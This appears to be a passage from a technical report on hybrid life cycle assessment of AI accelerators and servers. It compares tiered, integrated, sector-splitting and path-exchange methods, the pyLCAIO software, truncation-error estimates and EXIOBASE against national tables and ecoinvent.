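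The main task is filling in Cu. For each process, the analyst finds the matching sector, multiplies the sector's purchases per euro by the price of the process's product, and removes duplicates with one of the corrections. The analyst can instead set these entries without the product's price by using the shared-input link that Agez and colleagues proposed in 2022.

For an AI server, the analyst could use separate columns for the processor, memory, packaging, board and host, each with its own sector and country. The column for memory made in South Korea would use Korean purchasing patterns, and the column for processors made in Taiwan would use Taiwanese ones. The analyst would not have the prices paid between production stages, but could substitute figures from cost studies such as Epoch AI's.

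The formula adds missing purchases to a process but leaves the process's own emissions unchanged, a weakness that matters for chips. Agez and colleagues give the example of a machine that is assigned more diesel but no more exhaust. Likewise, adding €100 of etching gas to a chip factory would count the emissions from making the gas but not the gas that escapes during etching, which can be the larger amount. The analyst should therefore take process gas emissions from factory data. Agez and colleagues also recommend applying the same correction to direct emissions as to purchases.

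### Joining all of ecoinvent to EXIOBASE

An analyst who fills the gaps in a server's inventory still relies on a database for the steel, copper and electricity behind it, and those entries also have gaps. In *Hybridization of complete PLCA and MRIO databases*, Agez, Wood and colleagues (2020) wrote a program called pyLCAIO to fill such gaps throughout a database. They used it to join ecoinvent 3.5 to EXIOBASE 3, with economic data for 2011.

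The program starts from a list that matches each ecoinvent process to one of EXIOBASE's 200 product groups. The researchers can draft this list from standard product codes and refine it by hand. Next, the program matches regions. Ecoinvent has a "rest of the world" entry for many products, and the countries it covers vary by product. For lemons, which had separate entries for Mexico, Turkey and Spain, it covered every other country. The program works out which countries are left and averages their purchasing patterns, weighted by production.

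It then sets aside the processes that it should not complete directly:

| Process in ecoinvent | Share |
|---|---|
| Completed with EXIOBASE data | 32% |
| Markets, which only mix and deliver products | 27% |
| Products with no known price | 14% |
| Steps within one company, such as a farmer's ploughing | 12% |
| Inputs that cost more than the product | 5% |
| Products priced above €100,000 | 5% |
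| Empty processes | 4% |
| Countries without their own data in EXIOBASE | 1% |

Completing both a market and the factories that supply it would add the same missing inputs twice. The processes that the program does not complete still change, because they use inputs from processes that it has completed.

For the processes that remain, the program multiplies each sector's purchases by the price of the product. It takes most prices from ecoinvent and raises them by 13 per cent to convert them from 2005 to 2011. This gives the uncorrected additions, and four rules then delete the likely duplicates. Agez and colleagues illustrate them with a chromium steel pipe:

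1. If the inventory already contains something from a product group, the program adds nothing more from that group. The pipe's inventory includes hydroelectricity, so the program deletes the sector's hydroelectricity.
2. If an input would end up as part of the product's weight, the program deletes it. Ecoinvent's compilers check that the materials going into a process match what comes out, so a missing ore probably means that the process uses none. The program therefore deletes iron ore from the pipe's additions.
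3. If the database's compilers check a type of input carefully, the program treats its absence as real. Solid fuels in metal production are one case.
4. If the inventory already contains an input that does the same job, the program deletes the alternatives. Because the pipe's inventory has hydroelectricity, the program also deletes electricity from coal.

To apply these rules to thousands of processes, the researchers grouped EXIOBASE's products into 23 categories by how firms make them and 5 by function. The inputs that remained were mostly services, such as business travel, wholesale trade and research, and they raised the median process's climate impact by 7 per cent. The researchers also removed the food that companies buy for their staff, reasoning that people would eat anyway.

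Agez and colleagues designed the rules to leave a gap rather than risk counting an input twice, so the estimated impact of a product completed this way is likely to remain too low. The by-product correction would not have suited a whole database, because applying it to every process and its direct emissions forces each process back to its sector's average and makes the results identical to those of plain input-output analysis.

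The program works less well for AI hardware than for steel pipes. Most of the chemicals and gases that a chip factory buys do not end up in the chip, so the weight rule is of little use for them. The result then depends on the product-group rule, under which a single listed chemical could block every other chemical in its group. The price limit in the original settings would also exclude a server with eight $30,000 accelerators, which costs at least $240,000. Users can change the settings, but it is better to let the program complete the background materials and have the analyst complete the chips and servers by hand.

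### Full integration

Full integration fills in the part of the large matrix that systematic tiered assessment leaves at zero. That part holds the downstream cut-off matrix, Cd, which records how much of the product each sector buys per euro of its own output. The large matrix becomes:

```
[  Ap      −Cd     ]
[ −Cu    I − Aio   ]
```

An AI server can then appear as an input to other industries, and the analyst can study what happens across the economy as those industries buy more servers. Researchers have used the method this way for energy. One study in the review by Hagenaars and colleagues found that a biomass power plant in the Japanese prefecture of Kochi would bring environmental benefits and raise local economic output.

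The product is now in the calculation twice, in its own column and inside its old sector, so the analyst has to subtract it from the sector. Suppose an electronics sector sells €100 billion of goods a year and directly emits 30 million tonnes of CO2e, or 0.30 kg per euro. If accelerators account for €20 billion of the sales and 1 million tonnes of the emissions, the rest of the sector sells €80 billion and emits 29 million tonnes, or 0.36 kg per euro. The analyst has to make the same subtraction for the sector's purchases and sales.

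According to Weinold and Majeau-Bettez, most studies that use this method omit the subtraction, and recent reviews of hybrid methods barely mention it. Omitting it has little effect when the product is a tiny part of its sector, but the effect would not be small for accelerators in Taiwan's or South Korea's electronics sector today.

The analyst would need yearly production volumes for each type of server and a breakdown of sales by buying industry. Manufacturers publish revenue for broad product lines but not these details. Cd would also contain almost no server sales until the analyst moved capital goods into the table of purchases, because standard tables record servers as investment.

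### Splitting a sector

In this approach, the analyst divides a broad sector of the input-output table in two. For example, EXIOBASE's communication equipment sector could become accelerators and everything else. The analyst uses process and cost data to estimate the new sector's purchases and emissions, subtracts them from the original sector, and applies the usual multiplier formula.

Hybrid results can be much lower or higher than plain input-output figures. Hagenaars and colleagues cite a study of building materials in which the hybrid figure for embodied energy was 59 per cent lower than the input-output figure for adhesives and 181 per cent higher for aluminium. An average for the electronics sector could be equally inaccurate for accelerators.

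Splitting a sector requires little knowledge of process databases and works well for a quick look at a new technology. For an AI server, the analyst would need the new sector's total output, its spending on each input and its customers. Most studies lack data on customers and copy the old sector's pattern of sales. This would assume that accelerators are sold to the same mix of customers as televisions and phones, which is plainly wrong but matters little if the only aim is the footprint of one server. A more serious limitation is that the split corrects only one sector, so the sectors that supply chemicals, machinery and electricity remain as broad as before.

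### Path exchange

Path exchange also starts from an input-output estimate. The analyst breaks the estimate into supply chains, or paths, such as the electricity that a chip factory uses to make chips for a server. The analyst then ranks the paths by emissions, replaces the largest ones with process data, and keeps the input-output values for the rest.

Suppose the input-output estimate for a server is 10,000 kg, of which the path for chip-factory electricity accounts for 2,500 kg. If factory data give 1,200 kg for the same electricity, the analyst subtracts the 2,500 kg and adds the 1,200 kg, which makes the new total 8,700 kg. The analyst then does the same for memory, packaging and other large items. This method gives a complete boundary from the start. Researchers have used it to build EPiC, a public database of Australian construction materials.

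Hagenaars and colleagues rate the method's dependence on prices as low to medium, because it needs only the price of the product under study. For an AI server, that price includes the accelerator maker's large profit, so the analyst would have to either start from the production cost or replace so many paths that little of the original estimate remained.

Supporters have also claimed that path exchange inherently avoids double counting, since each piece of process data replaces a piece of sector data. Weinold and Majeau-Bettez (2026) reject this claim in *Critical analysis of the path-exchange method for hybrid life cycle assessment*. They prove that the method is mathematically the same as a tiered assessment with the binary correction, so it has that correction's weaknesses.

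The method also produces too many paths to calculate individually, because their number grows as Nⁿ, where N is the number of sectors and n the number of steps. With EXIOBASE's 9,800 columns, there could be over 900 billion three-step paths. Software has to ignore the smaller paths or calculate the remainder with a matrix, and an analyst who needs the matrix anyway could have used it throughout. Weinold and Majeau-Bettez advise against the method. Hagenaars and colleagues had recommended it for comparing products because it treats them consistently, but a systematic tiered assessment can do that too.

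### Are there really five methods?

Weinold and Majeau-Bettez (2025) write all the established hybrid methods in the same matrix form and conclude that only two are distinct. In a tiered method, inputs flow only from sectors to processes. In an integrated method, they also flow from processes to sectors. In this form, splitting a sector is full integration with money in place of physical units, and path exchange is a tiered method.

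The classification by Hagenaars and colleagues is still useful, because the five procedures require different data and are prone to different mistakes. But readers can tell little about a study's quality from its label. Weinold and Majeau-Bettez found that analysts often give the same calculation different names. Readers learn more by checking whether Cd is zero, how the analyst filled in Cu and which correction removed the duplicates.

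### Software

The main public tool is still pyLCAIO, which is free and open source, although users need access to ecoinvent. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyLCAIO* describes version 3.0 as a complete rewrite based on Brightway, an open-source life cycle assessment program. It supports ecoinvent 3.10 and automatically includes EXIOBASE's capital goods, which the 2020 study left out. This is an improvement for chips, whose factories need a lot of equipment, but it raises the risk of double-counting machines that ecoinvent already includes.

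Version 3.0 of pyLCAIO does not work with EXIOBASE releases after 3.9, so users must adapt the code to use the 3.10.1 tables. The Ecosyste.ms record of the project's code, *pyLCAIO*, dates the last update to July 2025.

Other researchers have partly automated path exchange, but Hagenaars and colleagues note that this software is not public. greengraph's *Related Software* lists several supporting packages, including Pymrio and a tool from ETH Zurich for regionalising process databases with multi-regional tables. None of these packages contains data on what is inside an accelerator. They can complete the entries for copper or electricity, but the analyst still has to compile the chip's inventory and choose how to correct for double counting.

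### Which method to use

Systematic tiered assessment is the best choice for the footprint of one accelerator or server because it keeps the process data intact, shows every addition in one matrix and does not need sales figures. The analyst should enter known zeros by hand and use the price to limit the total. Where it is unclear whether the process data fully cover an input, such as chemicals, it is worth calculating the result once with the binary correction and once with the by-product correction, and reporting the range. Hagenaars and colleagues note that researchers have yet to quantify the uncertainty from these corrections.

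The same method suits comparisons between products, provided the analyst applies the same rules to each. If the analyst used the binary correction for one server and the by-product correction for another, the difference in results would mostly come from the corrections.

Tiered addition is good enough for a company's first estimate of its equipment emissions, if the company keeps a list showing which source covers each purchase. Splitting a sector is a reasonable shortcut for a new type of hardware with no process inventory, as long as its production cost is known. Full integration is the right method for estimating how a data centre boom would change emissions across an economy, but the sales data it needs are not available for AI servers. Until they are, it is more honest to multiply a tiered assessment of one server by the number of servers than to build an integrated model on invented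 sales data.

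## How much process-based studies leave out

Adding input-output data is worth the effort only if process inventories miss a substantial share of emissions. The inventories of AI hardware from Google, NVIDIA and Falk's team are all process-based, and a process inventory alone can't show how much it omits. Hybrid studies of desktop computers, laptops and chips from the early 2000s give a rough idea, because their analysts had to decide which inputs to estimate from process data and which from input-output data.

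### Desktop and laptop computers

Williams (2004), in *Revisiting energy used to manufacture a desktop computer*, a conference paper, estimated that making a desktop computer with a 17-inch cathode-ray monitor took 7,320 megajoules (MJ) of energy. The journal version, published later that year, lowered the figure to 6,400 MJ, which is the one that later authors such as Hopper and Rice cite. A blog post, Fat Knowledge's *50 Gallons of Gasoline in Each PC* (2006), reproduces the journal paper's breakdown:

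| Item | Energy (MJ) | Type of data |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk materials for computer and monitor | 1,570 | Process |
| Chip fabrication | 909 | Process |
| Monitor manufacture | 255 | Process |
| Computer assembly | 219 | Process |
| Silicon wafers | 137 | Process |
| Printed circuit boards | 54 | Process |
| Chip-making equipment | 498 | Input-output |
| Disk drives and other parts | 448 | Input-output |
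| Chemicals for electronics | 447 | Input-output |
| Transport | 351 | Input-output |
| Passive components | 146 | Input-output |
| Packaging and documentation | 137 | Input-output |
| All other processes | 1,192 | Input-output |

Input-output data supplied 3,219 MJ, almost exactly half of the total energy. An analyst with better data could have modelled part of this step by step, because disk drives, chemicals, transport and packaging are physical inputs. The inputs that process studies most often leave out are the chip-making equipment and the "other processes", which together make up 1,690 MJ, or 26 per cent of the total.

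An earlier process study, sponsored by the European Union in 1998, found only 3,630 MJ, 43 per cent less than the hybrid total. Williams put the plausible range at 5,000 to 16,000 MJ under pessimistic assumptions about both kinds of data, so even the low end is well above the process result. The gap may have causes other than truncation. To find out why assessments of desktop computers disagree so much, *Sources of Variation in Life Cycle Assessments of Desktop Computers* (Teehan and Kandlikar, 2012) separated the amount of each component from the impact assigned to it.

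Deng, Babbitt and Williams (2011), in *Economic-balance hybrid LCA extended with uncertainty analysis*, assessed a 2001 Dell laptop. They used factory data on materials and energy where available and an input-output model for the remaining processes. They also developed a way to estimate the uncertainty from prices. Making the laptop took 3,010 to 4,340 MJ of energy and emitted 227 to 270 kg of CO2.

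They describe this as 52 to 67 per cent less energy than a desktop needs, which implies a desktop figure of about 9,000 MJ rather than 6,400. The figures probably differ because the desktop table counts each kilowatt-hour as 3.6 MJ, the energy it delivers, while the laptop study counts primary energy, which includes the fuel energy that power stations lose as heat. At 10.7 MJ of fuel per kilowatt-hour, a common conversion at the time, the desktop's 430 kWh of electricity would raise its total to about 9,450 MJ. Comparing the laptop with the unconverted 6,400 MJ would make the saving look smaller, at 32 to 53 per cent.

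Deng and colleagues call the truncation error in their process data "significant", but their abstract gives no percentage. Deng reports the same laptop results in a thesis, *Hybrid Life Cycle Assessment and Dynamic Trend Measurement of Personal Computers*, and concludes that a reasonable estimate for a computer needs some form of hybrid analysis. ASU News reports in *Factory is where our computers eat up most energy* that the laptop's materials account for only 10 per cent of its carbon emissions. That fits the A100 teardown, in which a detailed analysis of the card's elements barely changed the carbon estimate.

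None of these shares applies directly to AI hardware, because cathode-ray monitors have since disappeared and a server contains different parts in different proportions. Manufacturing's share of lifetime energy also depends on how much a machine is used. It was 81 per cent for the desktop at three hours of use a day, but Hopper and Rice put it at 35 per cent for a machine that runs continuously for three years, which is closer to how a data centre works.

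### Chip making

Krishnan, Boyd and colleagues (2008), in *A Hybrid Life Cycle Inventory of Nano-Scale Semiconductor Manufacturing*, studied chip manufacturing, the part of the supply chain that matters most for accelerators. Their unit was one 300-millimetre wafer, enough for 442 working processors similar to Intel's Pentium 4. They modelled 195 production steps, mostly with measurements from Applied Materials, and added the pumps, air conditioning and water purification that the factory needs.

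| Item | Primary energy per wafer (MJ) | Type of data |
|---|---|---|
| Running the chip factory | 7,100 | Process |
| Producing the silicon wafer | 2,900 | Process |
| Chemicals with process data | 580 | Process |
| Other chemicals | 930 | Input-output |
| Factory equipment | 2,500 | Input-output |

The published total is 14,100 MJ, slightly more than the sum of the rounded items. Input-output data supplied 24 per cent of it, half their share in the desktop study.

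A typical factory had $1.1 billion of equipment, started 6,000 wafers a week and kept its machines for ten years, so each wafer's share of the equipment was about $353. The American semiconductor machinery sector used 7.09 MJ per dollar of output, which gives an estimate of 2,500 MJ per wafer for making the equipment. If the machines lasted only five years, the figure would double. Krishnan and colleagues left out spare parts and upgrades, so the true figure may well be higher.

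The energy used to make the chemicals was harder to estimate because speciality chemicals for chips cost $10 to $100 per kilogram, compared with about $1 for bulk chemicals. Multiplying their cost by the energy per dollar of bulk chemicals would greatly overestimate the energy. Krishnan and colleagues instead took the energy per dollar of the sector that contains photographic film, 7.5 MJ, and multiplied it by $124 of chemicals per wafer.

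*Using a Hybrid Approach to Evaluate Semiconductor Life Cycle Environmental Issues* (Krishnan, Boyd and colleagues, 2004), an earlier conference paper by several of the same researchers, gives an example of the error they were avoiding. It examines nitrogen trifluoride, a gas that chipmakers use to clean their machines. Making a kilogram of it from fluorine and ammonia takes 4.65 MJ, and the kilogram sells for $132, so this step uses about 0.035 MJ per dollar. The paper gives the average for inorganic chemicals as 36.9 MJ per dollar in one place and 26.2 in another, both hundreds of times higher. Counting the energy used to make the fluorine and ammonia closes much of the gap, because both take a lot of energy per dollar, but the sector average still overestimates the gas's energy use by 11.9 MJ per dollar.

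At 36.9 MJ per dollar, the $124 of chemicals in the later study would have added about 4,600 MJ instead of 930. This change in energy intensity alone would have raised the wafer's total by a quarter.

Even the hybrid total is incomplete. Krishnan and colleagues added input-output data only for inputs they had listed, so they ran the model for the whole semiconductor sector to see what the list might lack. They found eight sectors they had probably left out, including transport, wholesale trade, warehousing and company management, and estimated that they had missed at least 12 per cent of the energy. If that means 12 per cent of the true total, the true total is about 16,000 MJ and the process data cover only two-thirds of it.

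A case study of printed circuit board production gives a similar figure. *Improving the integrated hybrid LCA in the upstream scope 3 emissions inventory* reports that a process inventory traced back three tiers of suppliers covers 64 per cent of the emissions. The paper's improved method covers 92 per cent.

The shares in the wafer study are for energy and would be different for greenhouse gases. The factory also released process gases equivalent to about 48 kg of CO2 per wafer, or about 224 kg without equipment to destroy them. These emissions are in the process data, so including them would tend to lower the input-output share.

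The study covers a single processor and stops before packaging, whereas an accelerator combines several processor dies with stacks of memory that account for about half of its manufacturing footprint. The machines in a leading chip factory also cost far more than they did in 2008. If the cost of equipment per wafer has grown faster than the factory's own energy use, process inventories that leave out equipment now miss a larger share than they did for the Pentium 4.

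### Where "20 to 50 per cent" comes from

The range of 20 to 50 per cent that Hagenaars and colleagues cite is not specific to electronics. Its upper end matches the "up to 50%" that *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results* (Yang, Heijungs and Brandão, 2017) attributes to Lenzen's work on truncation. *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches* also reports that the processes a study excludes can contribute as much as those it includes.

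Lenzen used an input-output table to estimate how much a process inventory leaves out, because no real product has a complete inventory to compare it with. The analyst calculates a product's total from the table, recalculates it with only the first few rounds of purchases, and treats the shortfall as the truncation error, as in the earlier two-sector example of multipliers.

The percentage therefore depends on the table and the cut-off point, and a real process study doesn't stop at the same round for every input. NVIDIA's footprint of its H100 board draws on databases that cover electricity and metals many steps back, yet it may omit a design-software licence that NVIDIA pays for directly. The table also groups unlike products together, so some of the apparent truncation error may be aggregation error. Ward, Minx and colleagues reviewed the methods for measuring truncation and write that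 its exact size "remains debated".

The other approach compares process and hybrid results for the same product. When researchers added EXIOBASE data to the processes in ecoinvent, some impact scores rose by only a few per cent and others tripled, depending on the process and the type of impact. Where a score tripled, the original had left out two-thirds of the new total. Agez and colleagues found a median rise of 7 per cent for climate impact, but their rules for preventing double counting left gaps by design.

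Services are one reason that the results vary so much. Pomponi and Lenzen cite a study of the United States in which services directly produced 5 per cent of emissions but accounted for 38 per cent of the emissions from producing everything that final buyers consumed. Services are therefore too large to dismiss, despite their low direct emissions. The 38 per cent includes emissions from the goods and energy that service firms buy, so it doesn't mean that a server's inventory lacks 38 per cent of its emissions.

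A correction factor taken from the general range would be hard to justify for AI hardware. If NVIDIA's H100 figure of 164 kg leaves out 20 per cent of the true total, the total is 205 kg, and if it leaves out 50 per cent, the total is 328 kg. The range does not show which total is closer to the truth, or whether the share left out for this board falls within the range.

### An economy in which the hybrid is worse

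A hybrid total is normally larger than the process total it starts from, because the analyst adds to it. To find out whether the hybrid total is also more accurate, Yang and colleagues invented an economy in which they knew the true total. It has five processes: growing corn, growing wheat, generating energy, building machines and making popcorn.

In one example, making a kilogram of popcorn takes 0.5 kg of corn, 0.7 MJ of energy and 0.03 of a machine. The process itself emits 1 kg of CO2, and the full supply chain brings the total to 3.55 kg. Removing corn from the process data, as if the analyst had no figures for it, lowers the total to 2.36 kg, which is 34 per cent too low.

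The hybrid calculation filled the gap with an input-output table that combined corn and wheat into a single farming sector. The missing corn costs $1 per kilogram of popcorn. Growing a dollar's worth of corn emits 1 kg of CO2, while a dollar's worth of wheat emits 5 kg. Their weighted average is 3.3 kg, or about 3.5 kg with the sector's suppliers included. The hybrid result is therefore 5.87 kg, which is 65 per cent too high. Its error is almost twice that of the incomplete process result.

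The hybrid's error comes entirely from using the farming average for corn. Nothing is double counted, since the only addition is the missing corn. When Yang and colleagues lowered wheat's emissions from 7 to 2 kg per kilogram, close to corn's, the hybrid became more accurate than the process result. Its error fell to about 7 per cent, while the process result was still about 34 per cent too low.

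If the process data are otherwise correct, adding input-output data improves the total as long as the addition is less than twice the missing emissions. In the example, the missing corn accounts for 1.20 kg, but the farming sector supplied 3.51 kg, nearly three times as much. An addition that is too small still helps, because it moves the total toward the true value without passing it.

Yang and colleagues suggest that electricity is a good candidate for input-output data because it usually has its own sector in the tables. Vegetables are a poor candidate because even a detailed table groups crops that differ widely. Chip chemicals can fit their sectors at least as badly as vegetables do, and nitrogen trifluoride is an example.

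### The reply from Pomponi and Lenzen

Pomponi and Lenzen replied in the same journal that the popcorn economy made process analysis look more complete than it is. Its industries buy little from one another, so following the supply chain for a step or two captures nearly all of a product's impact.

They measured this with the dominant eigenvalue of the table of purchases. This is the ratio of the emissions added by one step back along the supply chain to those added by the step before, after enough steps for the ratio to settle. At 0.12, the value for the popcorn economy, each step adds about an eighth of what the previous one added, so the remainder soon becomes negligible. At 0.7, about a third of the remainder is still left after three more steps.

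The invented two-sector economy has an eigenvalue of 0.35. Doubling every purchase raises it to 0.70, so the first two rounds of suppliers account for a much smaller share of the emissions.

Real economies are much closer to the higher value. Pomponi and Lenzen list 0.82 for Italy, 0.71 for the United States, 0.67 for China and 0.64 for Taiwan. Even Rwanda's value of 0.39 is three times that of the popcorn economy. A process model of New Zealand dairy manufacturing that left out services and other non-material inputs had a value of only 0.197, which suggests that a low value can result from missing data.

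They then connected the industries in the popcorn economy more closely. In this version, farms and machine builders use twice as much energy, corn growing needs 25 times as much machinery, and the energy industry runs largely on corn. They report that leaving out corn now makes the process result 70.8 per cent too low, while combining corn and wheat makes the input-output result 70.0 per cent too high.

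That is close to a tie, and the 70.0 per cent belongs to a plain input-output estimate, because they didn't calculate a hybrid for the altered economy. The totals in their accepted manuscript also don't match the percentages. Recalculating everything from the manuscript's coefficients gives the following:

| kg CO2 per kg of popcorn | Economy of Yang and colleagues | Economy of Pomponi and Lenzen |
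|---|---|---|
| True total | 3.55 | 6.93 |
| Process data without corn | 2.36 (34% too low) | 2.39 (66% too low) |
| Hybrid | 5.87 (65% too high) | 8.7 (26% too high) |

The hybrid is now clearly more accurate than the process result, but only if the analyst updates the farming average. Demand from the energy industry leads farmers to grow far more corn, which lowers the sector's emissions from 3.3 to 2.0 kg per dollar. The manuscript still prints the old value. With that value, the hybrid result is 11.8 kg, which is 70 per cent too high and slightly less accurate than the process result. An input-output table that is some years behind a fast-growing industry could cause the same kind of error for AI hardware.

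The altered economy is also unrealistic because its businesses would go bankrupt, even though its eigenvalue resembles a real economy's. It keeps the original prices, at which farmers spend $2.90 on energy and machines to grow $2.00 worth of corn, and energy producers spend $1.43 to sell $1.00 worth of energy.

Pomponi and Lenzen's other example is a small model of bicycle production, with coefficients from ecoinvent and an eigenvalue of 0.72. The eigenvalue is high largely because moving a tonne of freight one kilometre takes 0.1 gigajoules in the model, about the energy in three litres of diesel. At that rate, a lorry carrying ten tonnes would burn nearly 30 litres per kilometre. With 0.002 gigajoules, which is closer to what an ordinary lorry needs, the eigenvalue falls to about 0.26.

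Their strongest evidence is therefore the national tables, which show that supply chains in real economies are long and that the popcorn economy understates truncation. However, an eigenvalue describes the most strongly linked industries in a whole economy, so it can't give the truncation error for one product. A product that needs little input from those industries may have a much more complete inventory than the national figure suggests.

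Pomponi and Lenzen are also right that the popcorn example merges two unusually different crops. When they changed corn's emissions from 1 to 2 kg per dollar and wheat's from 5 to 4, the error of the plain input-output estimate fell from 64 to 25 per cent. They recommend splitting up sectors with very different products even when the data are incomplete, as researchers did when they expanded Australia's official table from 106 sectors to 1,284.

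### What the later exchange settled

A parallel argument took place in *The International Journal of Life Cycle Assessment*. Yang had objected in a separate article that a boundary covering the whole economy assumes every supplier expands or shrinks along with the product. Gibon and Schaubroeck (2017) replied in *Lifting the fog on characteristics and limitations of hybrid LCA*, Yang responded, and Schaubroeck and Gibon (2017) replied again in *Outlining reasons to apply hybrid LCA*.

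Pomponi and Lenzen answer the objection by saying that input-output tables describe past purchases and were never meant to forecast. This is a good answer if the goal is to estimate the footprint of a server that has already been built. It is less convincing if the goal is to estimate how emissions would change if companies ordered a million more, because suppliers with spare capacity would respond differently from suppliers that have to build new factories.

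Yang and Heijungs (2019), in *Moving from completing system boundaries to more realistic modeling of the economy*, then conceded much of the original point, writing that a hybrid is "not necessarily but probably" closer to the result of an ideally complete process model. They instead questioned whether such a model is worth pursuing. For a policy that promotes corn ethanol, they argued, analysts should study how markets and land use would respond before worrying about distant suppliers.

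In *Both completing system boundaries and realistic modeling of the economy*, Schaubroeck (2018) answered that analysts need to complete the system boundaries and also model the economy realistically. He accepted that the more accurate approach will vary from case to case, and called for a broad empirical study of which changes to the method usually help.

In *Uncertainty implications of hybridization in life cycle assessment*, Suh and Perkins took an existing process study of jacket manufacturing and filled its gaps one at a time with input-output data. After each addition they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the result many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. This shows how far each addition moves the estimate and how much it widens or narrows the spread. The journal version, *Uncertainty Implications of Hybrid Approach in LCA*, describes the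 question as one of precision versus accuracy. The simulation can measure precision but not accuracy, because nobody knows the jacket's true footprint.

Yang and colleagues proved that a more complete boundary doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer, and none of the replies refutes this. Pomponi and Lenzen showed that the example Yang and colleagues used was a poor guide to how often a more complete boundary makes the answer worse. Given what Yang and Heijungs conceded, it is reasonable to assume that a more complete boundary improves the answer for an ordinary product. That assumption is harder to make for accelerators because their prices and chemicals are so far from the sector averages.

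NVIDIA's B200 has a process footprint of 284 kg per GPU. If that figure leaves out 20 per cent of the true total, 71 kg is missing, and under the less-than-twice test any addition below 142 kg improves the estimate. If it leaves out half, 284 kg is missing and the limit rises to 568 kg. In the earlier price example, the addition was 60 kg when based on the production cost and about 330 kg when based on the sale price. Adding 60 kg improves the estimate whether 71 kg or 284 kg is missing. Adding 330 kg improves it only if more than about 165 kg is missing, and if the gap is 71 kg, the total ends up about 259 kg too high. Until someone measures the gap, a low estimate of the missing inputs is the safer choice for an accelerator.

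## Comparing EXIOBASE, national tables and process data for electronics

Researchers have not measured how much any accelerator's inventory leaves out, but they have compared data sources for broader groups of equipment. Liu and colleagues calculated the emissions per euro of machinery, a category that includes computers, chips and communication equipment as well as vehicles and cranes. They used the national input-output tables of the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, as well as EXIOBASE 3.9.5 and the process database ecoinvent 3.8.

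EXIOBASE divides this machinery into seven groups. The national tables have 94 matching sectors for the United States, 79 for Japan, 70 for South Korea and 28 for China. The input-output data are for 2017, or 2015 for Japan. To find whether any differences came from the purchase data or the emissions data, Liu and colleagues merged the national sectors into EXIOBASE's groups and changed one part of the calculation at a time. They first replaced EXIOBASE's purchase data with each country's own, keeping EXIOBASE's emissions per euro, and then replaced those emissions figures with the country's own.

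The comparison leaves out fluorinated gases because some of the sources lack data on them. Liu and colleagues expect this to lower the results slightly, which is reasonable for machinery as a whole but not for chips, because chip factories release these gases during production. The comparison therefore misses one of the main differences between chip factories and other factories, and anyone who uses its multipliers for an accelerator has to add the gases separately.

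### How well the input-output tables agree

In most countries, the national values cluster around EXIOBASE's. The table shows the lowest and highest values for individual national sectors as multiples of the EXIOBASE value for their group.

| Country | National sectors | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94 | 0.29 | 3.7 |
| Japan | 79 | 0.50 | 2.7 |
| South Korea | 70 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
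| China | 28 | 0.65 | 1.74 |

The more detailed tables generally have wider ranges, as one would expect if EXIOBASE averages unlike products together. Liu and colleagues cite uncertainties of 50 to 130 per cent for machinery in global tables and argue that differences of up to 3.7-fold are large enough to be meaningful. An analyst can therefore rely on EXIOBASE for the order of magnitude but not for much more. The hypothetical server described earlier, with emissions of 24 tonnes, would instead have between 7 and 89 tonnes if it differed from its group as much as the most extreme American sectors do.

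South Korea's lowest value is a hundredth of EXIOBASE's, probably because of an error in EXIOBASE. The database gives South Korean office machinery, the group that contains servers, 4.8 kg CO2e per euro from domestic production alone and 5.9 kg with imports, while most other South Korean machinery has at most 0.75 kg. If a kilowatt-hour of electricity costs €0.10 and causes 0.5 kg CO2e, to take illustrative values, a euro of electricity causes 5 kg. A computer maker would then have to spend nearly all its revenue on electricity to match EXIOBASE's domestic figure.

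The anomaly disappeared when Liu and colleagues used South Korea's own emissions data, so they suspect that EXIOBASE's emissions for that group are wrong. A hundredth of 5.9 kg per euro is about 0.06 kg, which is low but possible for a national value. For the other South Korean groups, a hundredth of the EXIOBASE value would be below 0.01 kg, which is hard to believe for a manufactured product. Excluding South Korea, the national values range from about 3.4 times lower than EXIOBASE's to 3.7 times higher.

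A €100,000 server made in South Korea would have a footprint of 590 tonnes at the suspect value and at most 75 tonnes at the values for most other South Korean machinery. South Korean memory chips are in a different group, so the error does not affect them directly. However, the Leontief inverse carries the error into any product whose supply chain includes South Korean computers or computer parts. Analysts should check this entry in their version of EXIOBASE.

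For Chinese office machinery, EXIOBASE's figure for domestic production alone is higher than the figure based on China's national purchase data with imports included, although adding imports should raise the total. Liu and colleagues attribute this contradiction to how purchases are recorded. EXIOBASE seems to assign Chinese machinery makers too much iron, plastic and rubber, and too few chemicals and non-ferrous metals, both of which matter a great deal for electronics.

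The comparison also tests the national tables' assumption that foreign factories produce imports as domestic ones would. For Japan and China, the assumption usually changes the result by less than about 40 per cent. For the United States and South Korea, the difference can exceed a factor of two, and the national table is more likely to give the lower figure. USEEIO is therefore likely to underestimate the impacts of imported hardware because of this assumption, even though its sectors fit the hardware better.

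### Process data that come out higher

Liu and colleagues found that most of ecoinvent's values for machinery were higher than those from input-output tables, often exceeding EXIOBASE's, especially for general and electrical machinery. If truncation were the main difference between the methods, the process data would give lower results. Ecoinvent's values ranged from below 0.1 to over 50 kg CO2e per euro. When the researchers matched its products to the more detailed national sectors, they found almost no correlation between the two sets of values.

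This undermines the assumption that process data always undercount, but it does not show that ecoinvent's inventories are complete. Ecoinvent records emissions per item or per kilogram, so the comparison depends on the price used to convert them to emissions per euro. For example, if making a machine emits 1,500 kg and it sells for €1,000, the correct figure is 1.5 kg per euro. If the inventory includes only 1,000 kg but the database lists a price of €400, the result is 2.5 kg per euro, which is 67 per cent too high even though the inventory omits a third of the emissions.

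Errors like this are likely because more than half of ecoinvent's machinery prices leave out labour, profit and overheads. Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations.

The mix of products matters because ecoinvent lacks accurate production volumes, so a rare product counts as much as one made by the million. The highest value, 53 kg per euro, is for scandium oxide for fuel cells and exceeds the emissions from burning a euro's worth of coal. That value fell by about 78 per cent in ecoinvent 3.11. The lowest, about 0.004 kg per euro, is for an offshore oil platform, probably because its estimated price is high and its inventory omits activities such as material shipping and helicopter flights.

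The choice of countries also affects the comparison. Most ecoinvent entries describe "global" or "rest of world" production, and for electrical machinery only four are specific to the United States and two to Japan. Ecoinvent's average is closest to that of China's national table, which suggests that much of its data comes from Chinese manufacturers. A difference between those data and an American or Japanese multiplier can therefore reflect differences between countries as well as between methods.

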